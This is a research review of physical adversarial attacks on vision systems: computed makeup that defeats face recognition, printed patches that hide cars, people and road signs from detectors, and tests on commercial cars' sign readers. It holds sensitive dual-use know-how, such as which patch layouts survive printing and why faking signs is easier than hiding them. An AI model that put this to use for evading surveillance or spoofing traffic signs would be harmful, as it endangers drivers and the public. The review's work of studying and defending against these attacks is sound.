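The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames. Most people in random makeup still set it off, but nobody in computed makeup did. Random makeup was therefore a poor disguise over a whole attempt, even though the frame-by-frame results make it look moderately useful.

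Results for random makeup varied a lot between individuals. The system's recognition rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39% for one woman and rose from 49.52% to 54.46% for another. With only one walk per condition, the trial can't separate the effect of the makeup from that of how each woman held her head. The effect of computed makeup was too large for this uncertainty to matter. The highest recognition rate for any of its wearers was 5.22%, and the system did not recognise 12 of the 20 in any frame.

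Twenty successes in twenty attempts show that the attack can work, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. The 95% confidence interval allows for a failure rate of up to 17% among similar people. The attempts also involved only one recognition model and young adults with professionally applied makeup. People who copy a design onto their own faces might succeed less often.

### Makeup designed by a generative network

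Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, used a generative network to design the makeup. They trained a recogniser to tell eight laboratory colleagues apart, then trained the network to add full-face makeup that would make the recogniser misidentify the wearer. Because people can't copy a design onto skin exactly, they blurred the generated makeup during training so that the attack wouldn't depend on sharp edges. This is a simple form of expectation over transformation, with the blur representing errors in applying the makeup by hand.

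One of the eight then had a design painted on his face. The paint differed visibly from the drawn version, but the recogniser didn't identify him in any frame of the video. In 34% of frames it misidentified him as one particular colleague.

The makeup's contribution is harder to establish. Lin and colleagues give 84% and 96% in their text as the accuracy of the attack against two versions of the recogniser, but a caption describes the same figures as the share of frames in which each version recognised the attacker as himself. The caption makes more sense, because the 84% would then be a baseline that the makeup reduced to zero. The researchers also report no test with random makeup, so the trial can't show whether just any heavy makeup would have confused this recogniser.

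There are other reasons to treat the result only as evidence that the attack is possible. Lin and colleagues had full access to the recogniser they tested the makeup on. It could answer only with one of eight names, whereas a watch-list system can also report no match. Some of the physical attempts to make the wearer pass for a chosen colleague failed. The researchers mark these failures on their pictures but don't give an overall rate.

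Ordinary makeup can also interfere with face recognition. Guetta and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Dantcheva, Chen and Ross, who collected photographs of women wearing real makeup from YouTube tutorials and made a second set with makeup added by software. Recognition systems did worse with makeup in both sets. Because the sets were separate, they can't show how closely digital makeup matches real makeup on the same face.

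A similar trial for age checks could set the threshold at 25 and use adults aged 20 to 24 in place of minors. Each adult would take the check on a phone with no makeup, with ordinary makeup and with makeup intended to make them look older, repeating each condition several times. The repeated checks without makeup would show how often an estimate crosses the threshold by chance, which the tests on edited photographs of teenagers did not establish. Comparing the two kinds of makeup would show whether the ageing design has more effect than ordinary makeup.

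### Patches on and around parked cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, compared two attacks on screen and outdoors, and the one that worked better on screen worked worse outdoors. Both were meant to hide cars from a detector that looks down from above, as a drone or satellite does. For one attack, they computed a pattern for a poster on the car's roof, and for the other, patterns for three strips on the ground around the car. They printed both and filmed parked and moving cars from the tenth floor of a building. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3, and used it both to design the patterns and to test them.

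Their main measure is the fall in the detector's confidence that a car is present. On screen, they could compare each image with and without the pattern. Outdoors, they could not film the same frame both ways, so they compared the average confidence for frames with a pattern to the average for frames without one. The table gives the fall on the same side street, and the outdoor figures are for parked cars in sunlight.

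| Test | Poster on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| On screen, average over cars | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Outdoors, grey car | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Outdoors, white car | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The strips were ten points ahead of the poster on screen, but outdoors the poster was ahead by 18 points on the grey car and 46 points on the white one. The poster kept its full effect outdoors, while the strips lost 30% of theirs on one car and 69% on the other.

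Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the screen test with similar results (72.59% for the poster and 85.51% for the strips). Their explanation is that software can place the strips exactly, but on a street, a small placement error or a change of viewpoint shifts them relative to the car, while a poster on the roof always moves with it. This is plausible and would be easy to check by moving the strips a little at a time, but neither study reports doing so.

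Woo and Lee discuss outdoor results at length but produced none of their own. They credit their outdoor table to Du and colleagues, and its numbers are the same. The evidence for the reversal therefore still comes from two cars in one street. Du and colleagues collected 4,699 frames of cars with patterns there, which at 25 frames per second is just over three minutes of video, divided among eight combinations of car, pattern, light and motion.

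The apparent reversal also depends on the choice of measure. Woo and Lee report a second score, mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy that rises when the detector finds more of the objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. On screen it was 56.22% without a pattern, 7.46% with the strips and 5.98% with the poster. By this measure the poster was already slightly stronger than the strips before printing, so there may be no reversal to explain.

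The two measures also give conflicting results on whether training with simulated weather helps. Both teams designed some patterns on images with added fog, rain, snow and lighting changes to try to make the patterns more robust. They concluded that this didn't help, because the resulting patterns reduced the detector's confidence by less. But in Woo and Lee's accuracy figures, the weather-trained patterns were stronger in every layout. For the poster, for example, accuracy was 4.10% with the weather-trained pattern and 5.98% with the other.

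Du and colleagues left the weather-trained patterns out of their outdoor trial because of the simulation results. Physical tests are hard to arrange (this one needed approval from the aviation authorities), so using simulation to decide what to print is reasonable. But the outdoor trial then could not show whether leaving those patterns out was a mistake.

The second location was a car park, filmed from a drone at a height of 60 metres. Only the roof posters were tested there, because the cars stood too close together for strips.

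| Test in the car park | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Random poster, on screen | 51.3% |
| Computed poster, on screen | 87.8% |
| Computed poster, blue car in shade | 79.2% |
| Computed poster, grey car in sun | 49.1% |
| Computed poster, white car in sun | 25.4% |

On two of the three real cars, the computed poster did no better than a random pattern had done in simulation. Any busy print on a car's roof makes the car look less like a car, and Du and colleagues didn't test random posters on the real cars, so they couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the design. Guetta and colleagues could separate the two effects because they also tested random makeup.

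A fall in confidence may not hide the car either. If the detector's confidence starts at 0.9, as is typical in the examples Du and colleagues show, a 25% fall leaves it at about 0.67. That is above the 0.5 threshold they used for detection, so the detector would still report the car.

The white car tests also show that results from one location may not carry over to another. With a roof poster in sunlight, the detector's confidence fell by 71.5% on the street and 25.4% in the car park. This 46-point difference is larger than most of the differences between on-screen and physical tests. The researchers designed a separate poster for each place and used different cameras and heights, and any of these could be the cause.

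### A defence that fell behind in front of a phone

Rankings of defences can change in the same way. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches, mainly patches that hide people from a detector. Many of these defences look for the patch and blank it out before the detector runs. The three best were almost level on edited images. They raised the average precision for people from 30.74% without a defence to 76.53% with NutNet, 76.12% with PAD and 75.94% with NAPGuard.

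The researchers then tested 30 of the patches physically. They used a phone to take 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from many angles and under five levels of light. Defences that had worked well on screen generally worked well again, but many that had done worse than PAD on screen now did better. PAD still found and removed the patches, but it also mistook people for patches, which caused errors in the detector.

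Zheng and colleagues also measured how closely the area that each defence blanked out matched the real patch, and PAD blanked out large areas of background even on the edited images. Its average precision stayed high there, so ranking defences by that score alone hid the fault. Researchers could have predicted PAD's trouble from the simulation if they had looked at what it erased as well as how often the detector was right. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video whatever its accuracy.

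The physical results depend on the conditions the researchers chose. Without a defence, the average precision for people was about 60% at close range and 85% at nine metres, because the patches weakened with distance. The defences scored 30% to 50% lower when the patch faced the camera to within about 30 degrees than at other angles, so taking most of the photographs from the side makes every defence look better. The right mix of angles to average over depends on where the owner of a real system puts the camera.

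With 540 frames and 30 patches, each patch appears in 18 frames on average, spread over all those conditions. That is enough to notice that PAD handles people poorly, but too few to rank defences with similar scores. Zheng and colleagues present the physical results mostly as graphs and draw only the broad conclusion.

### Whether natural looks cost strength

A patch of coloured noise attracts attention, so some attackers use generative models to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. Zheng and colleagues included two natural-looking types in their screen tests, GNAP and DM-NAP, the second of which is made with a diffusion model. The table compares them with three types that don't look natural. It gives the average precision for detecting people, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

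| Patch | How its makers designed it | No defence | With NutNet | With NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Pixel by pixel | 33.89% | 72.32% | 74.36% |
| T-SEA | Pixel by pixel | 36.57% | 68.03% | 79.21% |
| TC-EGA | Generative model, not natural-looking | 44.41% | 80.16% | 68.20% |
| DM-NAP | Diffusion model, natural-looking | 71.23% | 81.32% | 74.01% |
| GNAP | Generative model, natural-looking | 73.48% | 80.50% | 81.26% |

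On screen, natural-looking patches are much weaker than pixel-by-pixel patches. The generative model doesn't seem to be the reason, because TC-EGA also uses one and comes much closer to the strength of pixel-by-pixel patches. The requirement to look natural is more likely the cause, because a patch that has to look like a dog can use far fewer patterns.

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against, because most defences improve the detector's score by only a few points, but these patches also did less damage to begin with. Under five of the six defences with reported scores, the detector still found people more reliably with either natural-looking patch than with any of the other three. Under the sixth, NAPGuard, the natural-looking DM-NAP was slightly stronger than AdvPatch and T-SEA. An attacker who needs to fool only the detector would therefore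 usually do better with one of the other patches, even when a defence is running. A natural-looking patch may be the better choice if a guard is also watching, but these scores don't measure whether a person would notice it.

Zheng and colleagues' physical tests compared defences under different conditions rather than kinds of patch, so they don't show whether the ranking of patches would stay the same after printing. It could change if the abstract patches depended on fine detail and the natural ones didn't, because printing and a few metres of distance would then weaken the abstract ones more. The researchers looked at fine detail for another reason and found little difference between the two groups. That makes a reversal from this cause less likely, though only photographs of printed patches could rule it out.

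The two makeup trials are consistent with the screen results, even though everyday-looking makeup worked so well in the trials. Guetta and colleagues allowed only everyday makeup, and Lin and colleagues chose the designs that looked most natural. Neither team tested conspicuous makeup, so nobody knows how much effectiveness they gave up. The corridor system so rarely recognized people wearing the computed makeup that any further gain would have been hard to see.

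### Trials that report only part of their results

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, criticise physical tests that show isolated successes without a fair comparison. Their own test was more controlled. They stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a room with fixed lighting and showed patches one after another on a flat display in front of each cut-out, so they could change the patch without moving anything else. They also tried a blank display and one showing random noise. These controls turned out to be necessary because the detector lost confidence in the more distant cut-outs even without a patch.

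This design is good for ranking patches but less good for estimating how well they would work in use. It avoids printing, which removes most of the fabrication gap, but a bright display may not behave like a printed shirt. On edited images, an older patch reduced the detector's average precision from 100% to 24.97%, and the two new patches reduced it to 22.23% and 16.28%. The new patches also did better than the old one at most distances and angles in the laboratory, so the ranking broadly held, although results varied widely between neighbouring distances.

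Bagley and colleagues then gave one new patch and the old one to real people, who moved and turned in front of the camera. Both patches worked some of the time but failed in most positions and rotations. The controlled test had used cardboard instead of people, so it left out much of what defeats a patch in practice, such as turning away or lowering the arms.

Bagley and colleagues published physical results only for YOLOv2, the detector they designed the patches for. They also tested other detectors on edited images. The new patches reduced average precision to between 27% and 34% on one small model, but left it at about 78% on the largest model of the same family. The researchers also ran physical tests on other detectors, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

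They deserve credit for mentioning these tests at all. Yet the missing figures would be the most useful for a forecast, because someone attacking a product usually has to rely on transfer. If other teams also leave out weak results, published success rates will overstate how often physical attacks work, even if each rate is correct. Suppose ten teams each test a patch physically, and three get a success rate of 80% while seven get 10%. The average is 31%, but a reader who sees only the three successful trials will believe it is 80%. Using more frames or better cameras in those three trials wouldn't correct the error.

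Other papers describe physical success without measuring it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed patches using two detectors at once to improve transfer. On edited images from one collection, they report that a third detector, not used in the design, had an average precision of 32.08% with the patch, compared with 52.07% when a plain white square covered the same area. They also printed patches and photographed them on vehicles and near people. They write that these achieved high success rates, but they give no rate, only example photographs. The photographs show that a printed patch can make a detector miss a vehicle, but they compare scenes only with and without the patch, omitting the white square that was a useful control in the edited images.

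A result labelled "physical" may still come from a simulator. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested patches against models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Without a patch, one of these models completed 98.25% of its tasks. With the strongest patch, it completed 5.75% under the heading "simulated" and 40.25% under "physical". These headings appear to describe where the patch came from, not where it was tested. The researchers designed the "physical" patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots, but seem to have tested it in the same simulator as the other patch. The scores without a patch are identical under both headings for all four groups of tasks, which would be unlikely if one set came from real robot arms. The 40.25% is therefore probably another simulation result, and can't confirm that the attack works in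 a laboratory.

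## Renderings compared with photographs of the same patch

The trials on parked cars compared an average on screen with an average outdoors, using different frames for each, so a difference between them could come from the printing, the light or the camera's position. A matched comparison removes the difference in camera position. The tester photographs a printed patch from many positions, renders the same patch from the same positions, and runs the classifier on both sets of pictures. If the two success rates agree in each group of positions, the simulation has predicted the real-world results correctly.

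Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared renderings of seven patches on everyday objects with photographs of the same patches. The renderings predicted the photographs well up to three metres and poorly beyond that, although overall agreement was 99.30%.

### Rebuilding a scene and placing the patch

AdvScene starts from photographs of an object without a patch, taken from many sides. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting turns them into a three-dimensional model made of soft coloured blobs, which can be viewed from positions where nobody took a photograph. Yuan and Zhang pick one view, the anchor view, and use an existing attack method to design a patch that makes a classifier give the object a particular wrong label. The attack method uses expectation over transformation to allow for some movement and changes in light, but it works from the anchor view alone.

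At this stage the patch is a flat picture seen from one side. Many arrangements of blobs would look right from that side, including a patch floating in front of the object. To rule these out, the software recolours the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them, and adds new ones close to the surface for fine detail. It also renders the model from other sides and penalises changes outside the patch.

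The tester can now move a virtual camera around the scene and record where the patch works. Yuan and Zhang call the result the operational envelope:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1},

where θ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, and S(θ) is 1 if the patch fools the classifier under those conditions and 0 if it does not. In practice they sample many conditions and report the success rate in each group, such as all views from one to three metres at a slight angle.

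For the physical test, they printed the patches and fixed them to three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. They took about 305 pictures per scene, worked out where the camera had been for each photograph of a patch, and rendered the scene from that position. For comparison, they tried the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to match the camera's position and pastes it onto a rendering of the clean scene.

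The rendered patch takes its colours from the design file, not the print, so comparing it with a photograph tests the fabrication gap and the capture gap together.

### Agreement by distance and angle

The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the attacker intended.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
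| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All images | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The pasted patch is least accurate close up at steep angles, where it succeeds in 59.85% of images and the real patch succeeds in almost none. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the pasted patch keeping something like its front view, which a real patch loses when the camera moves to the side. The error also makes the pasted patch a poor guide to which positions are dangerous, because the group where it succeeds most often is the one where the real patch succeeds least. Across the eight groups, its rank correlation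 with the photographs is 0.07, compared with 0.86 for AdvScene, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Up to three metres, AdvScene's predicted success rate is within about five percentage points of the rate in photographs. Beyond three metres, it overestimates success by 17 points in one group and 15 in the other, predicting about 1.7 times the real rate. The pasted patch is closer at that range, underestimating success by 11 to 12 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or in the camera's estimated position matter more for distant objects because those objects cover few pixels.

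At 45 degrees or more, the patches almost never worked from under a metre but worked more often from one to three metres than at any other position, which is hard to explain by position alone. Perhaps the two groups of photographs mostly show different objects. The close group's success rate of 0.19% requires at least 500 or so photographs, but most of them could show one or two objects whose patches happened to fail from the side. Yuan and Zhang don't give the number of photographs in each group or say which objects they show. The rates describe seven particular patches, and another seven might work from different distances and angles.

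### How a score of 99.30% hides the errors

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement with a consistency score, which for any group of images is

1 − |success rate in renderings − success rate in photographs|.

Over all the images, AdvScene's error is 45.96% − 45.26% = 0.70 points, which gives the 99.30%. The pasted patch scores 93.54%. The overall error is a weighted average of signed errors, so AdvScene's overestimates at long range partly cancel its underestimates elsewhere. A program that predicted 45% at every position would score 99.74% overall. When the size of the error is averaged over the eight groups, the average error is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the pasted patch. AdvScene is still clearly better, but neither is as good as its overall score suggests.

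The overall rates also depend on how many images come from each group. The pasted patch succeeds in at most 59.85% of images in any group and at most 13.89% beyond three metres. If the eight groups include every image, its overall rate of 51.72% means that no more than 18% of the images come from beyond three metres, so AdvScene's worst groups have little effect on its overall result. If a camera saw a sign head-on, half the time from one to three metres and half the time from further away, the expected success rate would be 43% based on the photographs and 53% based on AdvScene, a consistency of 90%.

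Even a perfect consistency score in every group would not mean that the patch succeeds in the same renderings as photographs. If success in a photograph were independent of success in the matching rendering, the two would agree in only about 50% of pairs at these overall rates, and the consistency score would still be 99.30%. Yuan and Zhang have the pairs, so they could have reported how often the patch succeeded in both pictures, in neither, only in the rendering, or only in the photograph. A tester needs those four numbers to know whether a patch works from one particular spot, such as the place where a gate's camera hangs.

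### From seven objects to driving scenes

The physical test used the same vision transformer to design and judge the patches, so it didn't show whether they transfer to other classifiers. The seven scenes were mostly static, and AdvScene doesn't model changes in light or weather, motion blur, or printing flaws. Light is likely to matter, since Zheng and colleagues found that their printed patches grew weaker as the light got brighter. Yuan and Zhang also didn't test a product, so the system gap remains unmeasured.

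They then used AdvScene on a much larger scale, without photographing more printed patches. They took 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 traffic-sign scenes from recordings by Waymo's self-driving cars. For each scene they varied nine properties of the view one at a time, such as distance, sideways angle and zoom, and rendered 2,457 views. For attacks that only needed to cause any error, they subtracted the failure rate without a patch, because classifiers also misclassify clean objects in awkward views.

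Patches meant to produce a particular label worked best near the anchor view and lost much of their effect as the camera moved away, while patches meant to hide an object or produce any wrong label worked over a wider range of views. In the driving scenes, this range was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The conditions in which the signs went undetected differed between the two detectors tested on these scenes. A patch designed for an object in one scene also had little effect on another object of the same kind elsewhere, such as a different book.

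These results are more believable as comparisons than as rates. Yuan and Zhang say they rely mainly on short and medium distances, where the physical test showed good agreement. But they report distance in the large runs only as a multiple of the distance in the anchor view, so a reader can't tell which renderings fall within three metres. In the Waymo recordings, the signs were probably nearly always further away than that. The attack there was also different, since it hid a sign from a detector, and there are no photographs to check whether AdvScene predicts its success.

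Some comparisons cannot be made in simulation. Yuan and Zhang found that encouraging a patch to use printable colours made little difference to its success. But the renderings use the colours in the file, so a patch with unprintable colours is not weakened by them, though it might be when printed.

### Photographed and rendered benchmarks

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) built *APRICOT*, a benchmark of real photographs that different teams can use to compare their results. They printed 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of the patches in public places, from whatever distance and angle they liked. The researchers also pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs.

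When Braunegg and colleagues tested patches on the detector used to design them, the patches succeeded far less often in photographs than when pasted into images. Faster R-CNN detected the intended object in 50% of the pasted images and 17% of the photographs. But the photographed patches were also smaller, typically covering about 2% of the image compared with 5% to 25% for the pasted ones, and small patches succeed much less often. The researchers also give success rates for patches that cover less than 10% of the image, 10% to 20%, and more than 20%, which can be used to work out what the pasted test would have predicted with the photographs' mix of sizes.

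| Detector | Pasted, as tested | Pasted, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% |

Adjusting for patch size removes most of the apparent sim-to-real gap. Against Faster R-CNN, the photographed patches did better than the adjusted forecast. The adjustment is rough, because the smallest size group still compares pasted patches of 5% to 10% with photographed ones that are mostly smaller, and the backgrounds also differ. But it does show that the drop from 50% to 17% can't be used to estimate how printing and photographing affect a patch. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that fooling detectors in uncontrolled places is hard. That is true of the photographs their volunteers took, but it would have been easier with a closer camera.

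Patch size may not explain the whole difference between pasted images and photographs. Small patches designed on Faster R-CNN fooled it in 80% of pasted images and 41% of photographs, counting any false detection on the patch, not only the intended object. The patches were even smaller in the photographs, and without photographs and pasted images of matching size, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to size.

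*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) instead digitally adds patches to 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, its software works out the perspective from the sign's corners or outline and adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign. Only the streets and signs are real, although Yuan and Zhang class REAP with APRICOT as a real-capture benchmark.

To check their renderings, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, one with a printed patch and one without. They rendered the patch onto the clean photograph in each pair and measured how far its corners and colours were from those of the printed patch in the other. They used these measurements to choose the best rendering method. They do not report whether the rendered and printed patches fooled a detector equally often, which is the comparison AdvScene makes. Even a small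 colour error can change how a patch affects the detector, because the attack may depend on that colour.

REAP does show how much a forecast can change with more careful rendering. Hingun and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on a simpler benchmark, in which software pastes an artificial sign with a patch onto a street scene. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of signs recognised without the patch that a detector missed or misread with it. For the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN's flip rate was 73.1% on the simple benchmark and 39.2% on REAP's version with signs grouped by shape and size. For a second detector, YOLOF, the rates were 88.6% and 38.9%. The two benchmarks' rankings of sign types by vulnerability also had no clear relation. Leaving out the lighting adjustment alone raised the flip rate by 14 to 23 percentage points, depending on the detector, apparently because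 patches that keep their full brightness on a sign in shadow are much too strong.

These methods differ in what the tester can change. APRICOT fixes the patches and the photographs, so testers can use it to evaluate a new detector or defence but not a new patch. REAP fixes the streets and camera positions but lets the tester change the patch. AdvScene fixes the patch and the place but lets the tester move the camera. A driving simulator lets the tester change all of these, and the simulated car can react to its camera images, but the streets are usually invented.

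### Whether simulated driving failures recur on real cars

A car's reaction matters because one misread frame may have no effect, or it may send the car to where the next frame is harder to read. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. More than half compared simulation directly with reality, for example by comparing camera images or the car's speed. Only eight reported how often the car passed or failed a test or how often the automated system had to disengage.

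Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. They call for paired tests that report both. The two errors have different consequences, and an average can hide them, just as AdvScene's overall score hides its errors at different distances.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) paired runs of a one-sixteenth-scale model car with runs of a simulated copy of the car and its track. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, training each separately for the two settings. They disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, noise or fog in 285 pairs of runs, and added an adversarial pattern in another 36. They scored each run by how badly and how early the car left the track.

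| Disturbance | Same severity | Worse in the simulator | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise, weather and similar | 165 of 285 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial pattern | 20 of 36 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

With ordinary disturbances, the car failed in 69% of simulated runs and 72% of real ones. Yuan and Zhang's formula gives a consistency of 97%, although the severity matched in only 58% of pairs. False confidence was also common, with the real car leaving the track in 25 of the 86 runs that Stocco and colleagues list as successes in the simulator.

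For adversarial patterns, the simulator erred in the other direction. One network failed in eight of its 12 simulated runs and in none of the real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real camera images are noisier than simulated ones, which makes the pattern less effective. They conclude that developers can test this kind of attack in simulation alone, since no real run was worse than its simulated counterpart. That would be reasonable for clearing a network that passes, if the same result held for other cars and attacks. But simulation is a poor way to estimate how often an attack succeeds, because the simulator overstated the damage in 16 of 36 runs. Software added the pattern to the camera's images even in the real runs, so the experiment did not test how printing, distance and angle affect a physical attack.

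Simulation was more useful for deciding what to test on the track. Among the 86 simulated successes, Stocco and colleagues picked out the 42 in which the network was least certain of its steering. Those 42 included 21 of the 25 runs that failed on the real car. The cut-off was the median of the same simulated data, and a new track might need a different one.

Another way to filter results is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it recurs in three simulators and as an artefact otherwise. This should remove faults peculiar to one simulator, but it can't remove faults that all three share, such as images that are too clean. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement among simulators doesn't establish that they agree with physical tests.

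Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source self-driving program, on a closed track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and went on. The tests did not include an attack on the car's vision. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat on the track, two that were unsafe in simulation and five that were safe. Five of the eight track runs of the unsafe versions were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of the safe versions were safe.

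The simulator was good at finding dangerous situations, since a random choice from the 1,294 would mostly have produced uneventful runs. The percentages are less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is 24% to 91%, even if we treat repeated runs of the same version as independent. Repeats also varied widely. In one version, the car's closest approach to the dummy was 4.8 metres in simulation and anywhere from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track.

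Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that scenarios chosen to expose failures don't show how often failures happen in use. In the figures from Fremont and colleagues, for example, if five-eighths of the simulated failures are real, they make up about 1.25% of all versions of the scene. Another 98% of versions were safe in simulation. If only 1.3% of those went wrong on the track, they would account for half of all the real failures, and 15 runs are far too few to rule that out.

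## Tests on commercial products

The full-size car on the closed track ran open-source software, so the researchers could run the same program in a simulator first. Nobody outside the company can do that with the sign reader in a production car or with a commercial face-matching service. An outside tester has to try the attack on the product itself. Such tests are slow and expensive, so the published ones involve few products and few attempts.

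In these tests, most attempts to hide a road sign from cars failed, but the cars often displayed signs that weren't there. Almost all the commercial evidence on generated makeup comes from image files uploaded to an online service.

### Hiding road signs from four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks, in which printed patches on a real sign are meant to stop a car from detecting it. They chose three published methods that had already worked physically on detectors other than the ones used to design them. These were RP2, from the Eykholt group's work with stickers on stop signs; SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019); and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). None of these groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with the original researchers' advice. On research models,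 the rebuilt RP2 and FTE succeeded about as often as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often (84.5% compared with 60.5%).

The carmakers' models were closed, so the team designed the patches on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches transferring to the cars' models. One of the four car models could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both. With three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign, there were 30 combinations, and the team drove past the sign three times for each.

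The attack success rate here is the share of drives on which the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the correct sign on all 15 drives without patches. Of the 30 combinations tested with patches, two hid the sign on all three drives and the other 28 never did. The attacks therefore succeeded on six of 90 drives, or 6.67%, whereas the transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6%.

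| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Drives with sign hidden, designed on YOLO v5 | Drives with sign hidden, designed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

FTE had by far the highest published transfer rate but never worked in these tests, although its makers had reported success against a commercial car of an undisclosed model. Two other methods hid the stop sign from the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, but neither hid a speed limit sign from it. A tester who had used only one of the surrogates would have missed one of the two weaknesses.

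Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% comes from a change in what the researchers counted. Papers on these attacks generally report the share of video frames in which a detector misses the sign, averaged over a range of distances. But a car has to detect the sign only once as it approaches, so a patch can hide the sign in most frames and still fail on every drive.

The team tested the patches only on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at the roof's speed limit of 5 mph. The test therefore doesn't show how the patches would perform in rain, at night or at ordinary speeds.

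Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts all sales of five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models without saying which four they tested. The tested brands' share is between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they left out.

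### Cars that store a sign once they have read it

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. On every trial, three of the cars behaved as if the sign were still there, while the fourth, which they call C1, did not. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but the three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

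Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the system stores the sign after a single clear sighting and the patch can no longer hide it. It makes faking a sign easier, because the false sign needs to fool the detector only once. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give the example of a drive toward a sign in which the attack always fails in one half and always works in the other, so its average success is 50%. A hiding attack would succeed on 0% of such drives, and a faking attack on 100%.

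To turn success in frames into success on a whole drive, they propose two formulas:

hiding success = the product, over all segments i, of fᵢ^(d/nvt)

faking success = 1 − the product, over all segments i, of (1 − aᵢ)^(d/nvt)

Here d is the distance from which the detector can normally read the sign, divided into n segments. The share of frames in which the attack works in segment i is fᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for faking. The car's speed is v, and t is the minimum time the car must see a sign to store it, so the car has d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If the tester chooses segments that each contain one chance, the exponent is 1 and the formulas multiply the segments' terms together.

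Suppose there are five such segments and the attack works in 80% of frames in each. Hiding then succeeds on 0.8⁵ = 33% of drives, and faking on 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%. If the attack works in only 50% of frames in each segment, hiding succeeds on 3% of drives and faking on 97%.

If memory works as Wang and colleagues describe, driving slowly for safety made the attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary street. Suppose a sign is readable from 30 metres and a car needs one second to store it. At 30 mph, the car has a little over two chances to store the sign, and by the formula a patch that works 80% of the time would hide it on about 61% of drives. At 5 mph, the car has more than 13 chances, and the patch would succeed on about 5% of drives.

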